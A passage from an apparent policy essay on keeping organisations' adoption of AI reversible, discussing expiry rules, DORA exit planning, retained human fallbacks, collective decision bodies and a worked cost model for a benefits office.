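Organisations can put off decisions too. Under an expiry rule, an organisation must stop using an AI system on a fixed date unless somebody renews its authorisation, so the system cannot stay in use just because nobody decided whether to keep it.

Experience with temporary laws suggests that renewal easily becomes routine. Britain passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act within days of the Birmingham pub bombings in November 1974, with powers meant to last six months. Parliament kept renewing or re-enacting them for a quarter of a century, then replaced them with a permanent law in 2000. In the United States, several surveillance powers in the 2001 Patriot Act were due to expire at the end of 2005. Congress made most of them permanent and repeatedly extended the rest.

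Expiry did eventually matter in the American case. In 2015, two years after Edward Snowden revealed that the government was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk, a renewal deadline helped force Congress to end the practice. The last of the temporary powers lapsed in 2020. A deadline seems to work better when new evidence emerges beforehand and somebody is willing to vote against renewal.

France has tried an expiry date for AI. A 2023 law let the authorities use software to look for abandoned bags, crowd surges and other events in camera footage during the Paris Olympics and at other large gatherings. The trial was to end in March 2025. An official evaluation found that the software's performance varied widely by task, but Parliament voted to extend the trial to 2027. The Constitutional Council struck down the extension in April 2025 because legislators had attached it to an unrelated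 transport bill. The government then put another extension into a bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics.

Renewal is also likely to be routine unless the organisation keeps another way to do the work. If the benefits office's caseworkers have gone by the time its authorisation expires after three years, refusing renewal would stop payments, so nobody will refuse. The person deciding also needs fresh evidence, such as an independent check of a random sample of refused claims, and should not be the manager who bought the software. All this takes staff time at every renewal, which is hard to justify for a tool that drafts emails.

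### Exit plans for financial firms

Finance has the strictest rules on preparing to leave a technology supplier. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, covers information and communications technology (ICT) that banks, insurers and other financial firms buy from outside suppliers. This would normally include an AI service rented through the cloud.

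Where such a service supports a critical or important function, the firm must have an exit strategy that covers the supplier's failure, worsening quality and the end of the contract. It must be able to leave without disrupting its business or harming its clients. It has to identify alternatives and plan how to move the service and its data to another supplier or back in-house. It must also document these plans, review them periodically and test them "sufficiently", a standard that varies with its size and risk. This goes well beyond the EU Data Act's right to switch, because the firm has to prepare for switching.

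DORA set an ambitious standard. The European Central Bank supervises the euro area's largest banks, and its *Outsourcing register* (2024) summarises what they reported about their contracts at the end of 2022. The banks had 10,427 contracts with outside suppliers for critical functions. They said they could not bring the work back in-house for 20 percent of these contracts, and could not find a substitute for 5 percent. About half of the contracts supported time-critical work.

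Those answers covered only what was impossible. *A Practitioner's Guide to IT Outsourcing*, by the Irish law firm Arthur Cox, cites a finding that about 82 percent of critical or important arrangements would be difficult or impossible to substitute. Of those, 95 percent would also be difficult or impossible to bring back in-house. The two sets of figures probably cover different firms, but together they suggest that leaving is usually possible but rarely easy.

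It is less clear whether banks test their exit plans properly, because no supervisor appears to have published a count of those that do. The ECB (2026) said in March that some banks were behind on renegotiating contracts and planning for business continuity, and that it would check during on-site inspections. Walker (2026) reports in *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks* that the ECB's latest review found deficiencies at 92 percent of lenders. That figure covers cybersecurity and ICT in general, so it can't show how many exit plans would fail.

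A bank can also run the wrong test. RegTech Analyst's *How DORA redefines ICT exit planning for financial firms* points out that restoring a system within the same supplier's cloud shows very little about a forced departure, when the bank may have lost some of its access and the replacement may not exist yet. One financial institution told Britain's competition authority that switching clouds would occupy about 1,000 employees for a year, so a complete test would be extremely expensive. A bank could more reasonably move one important application to another supplier, run it there for a week and use the result to correct its estimate for moving the rest.

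None of this obliges a bank to be able to work without AI, since it could satisfy DORA by moving to another supplier's model.

### Keeping people able to take over

A duty to keep a fallback would have to cover people as well as software. The EU AI Act requires that an overseer be able to stop a high-risk system, but it does not require the organisation to keep enough staff to do the work afterwards.

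Aviation comes closer, because since 2019 American airlines have had to train their pilots to fly by hand under difficult conditions, including when the airspeed readings are unreliable. Nearly all of the Boeing 747 pilots in the NASA simulator had trouble with that fault. The Federal Aviation Administration estimated that the training reforms containing this requirement would cost the industry between $274 million and $354 million and bring benefits about twice as large. Most of those benefits come from preventing crashes, so an office that uses AI to sort complaints could not expect a similar return.

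The US Naval Academy stopped teaching officers to navigate by the stars in 2006 because satellite navigation was much better. It brought the subject back in 2015, partly because it was concerned that an enemy could disrupt the satellites. America's merchant marine academy had never stopped teaching it, so expertise was still available. A benefits office that wanted to go back to working without AI might find nobody to learn from if every other office had adopted the same software.

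The office could instead permanently send a random tenth of its claims to caseworkers. Regular practice would preserve their skills, and the office could compare their decisions with the software's on similar claims to see whether the software was refusing too many people.

The objection to this is that an office that once had 100 caseworkers would have to keep paying about 10 of them, and the claimants they serve might wait longer. If the office then gave up the software, and each of those 10 could train three recruits every six months, it would need 18 months to get back to 100. The expense makes sense where a sudden failure would leave people without food or medical care, but not where the office could close for a few days or hire temporary staff.

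### Decisions by groups

Some people can't stop using AI without losing out to those who keep using it. Others, such as benefit claimants, never had a choice about whether it was used. In both cases, a body that can decide for the whole group may be more useful than a better individual opt-out.

German works councils, which a company's employees elect to represent them, have one of the strongest such powers. An employer needs the council's agreement before it introduces technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance, and a conciliation board decides if they can't agree. Courts interpret this rule broadly enough to cover much workplace software, but it covers AI only when the employer could use it for monitoring. In January 2024, a Hamburg court refused to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT through their own accounts, because the employer could not see what they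 did there.

Works councils are also better placed to prevent adoption than to reverse it. Either side can usually end an agreement with three months' notice, but on subjects like AI adoption its terms continue to apply until a new agreement replaces them. A council that regrets approving an AI system may have to accept it while negotiations continue. The council could avoid this by agreeing at the start that permission ends on a set date.

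Unions can win limits on AI through bargaining. The contract that ended the Hollywood screenwriters' 2023 strike let writers use AI if the studio agreed, but barred studios from requiring it. Winning that right to refuse took a 148-day strike, which workers with less bargaining power could not sustain.

A local body can also adopt the AI itself. The school board in Lockport, New York, approved a facial-recognition system costing about $1.4 million despite parents' objections, and the district switched it on in January 2020. The state legislature ordered a pause that December. In September 2023 the state's education commissioner banned facial recognition in all New York schools, after a state report concluded that its risks might outweigh its benefits. Parents had no personal setting that could stop the system, though some had sued to stop it.

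Collective reversal overrides people who want to keep using the AI. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that Italian programmers' output on the code-sharing site GitHub fell by around half in the first two working days, then recovered. Use of tools for bypassing internet blocks increased. OpenAI restored the service after changing the terms for everybody, giving users more information and a way to object to the use of their data in training.

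That drawback is easier to justify when one person's use harms others. A school has a good reason to set one rule for an exam graded on a curve, but less reason to stop a pupil from using AI to practise a language at home. In many workplaces, a group could compromise by having the AI off by default and letting employees turn it on.

### A test for claims of reversibility

Six questions are enough to test most claims that an organisation can reverse its adoption of AI. The table shows the answers for the benefits office before it takes any of these precautions.

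| Question | The office's answer | What the answer affects |
|---|---|---|
| Who can reverse? | The managers; claimants cannot | Whether the people harmed can make it happen |
| Do they know? | The managers know they can stop, but nobody checks refused claims for mistakes | The chance of reversal when it is warranted (q) |
| What does it cost now and in three years? | 12 now and 30 in three years | The cost of reversal (c) |
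| What will they return to? | Caseworkers, if any are left | The cost of reversal, and whether it is possible at all |
| Has it been tried? | No | How far to trust the estimate of the cost |
| What evidence would trigger it? | The managers have not agreed on any | The chance of reversal when it is warranted |

On the figures used earlier, adoption with no chance of reversal is worth −2. Suppose a failure takes a year to show, by which time going back costs 18, and the office acts on only 5 percent of failures. Suppose also that independent checks and an agreed trigger, such as a maximum share of wrongful refusals, would raise q, the share of failures the office acts on, to 80 percent. A rehearsed fallback would cost 1 a year and keep the cost of going back at 12.

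| What the office does | When a failure becomes apparent | q | c | Value of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | After 1 year | 0.05 | 18 | −1.82 |
| Keeps a fallback | After 1 year | 0.05 | 12 | −2.73 |
| Agrees a trigger | After 1 year | 0.8 | 18 | 0.88 |
| Does both | After 1 year | 0.8 | 12 | 1.32 |
| Agrees a trigger | After 3 years | 0.8 | 30 | −2 |
| Does both | After 3 years | 0.8 | 12 | −0.68 |

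A fallback alone makes adoption worse, because the office pays for caseworkers it will hardly ever call back. The trigger makes adoption worthwhile if failures appear within a year, and a fallback then adds another 0.44. If failures take three years to appear, the office should not adopt the software even with both precautions.

The answer to "Has it been tried?" can change the result as much as the trigger does. If a rehearsal showed that going back would cost 25, doing both would be worth −1.8 instead of 1.32. The office would be much better off learning this before signing the contract.

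A sensitive trigger could also lead the office to withdraw software that works, at a cost of 22 each time. If the office took both precautions and a failure showed within a year, adoption would stop being worthwhile if the office wrongly withdrew good software about 9 percent of the time. The office should therefore check a second sample of claims before it acts, unless the first shows serious harm.

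All of these figures assume that whoever decides also counts the claimants' losses. Managers who count only the office's losses will not pay to go back, even when the trigger is met. Adoption with a fallback is then worth −3, because the office pays for caseworkers and never uses them to replace the software. If a regulator could order the withdrawal once wrongful refusals passed the agreed limit, and did so in 80 percent of failures, adoption would again be worth 1.32.
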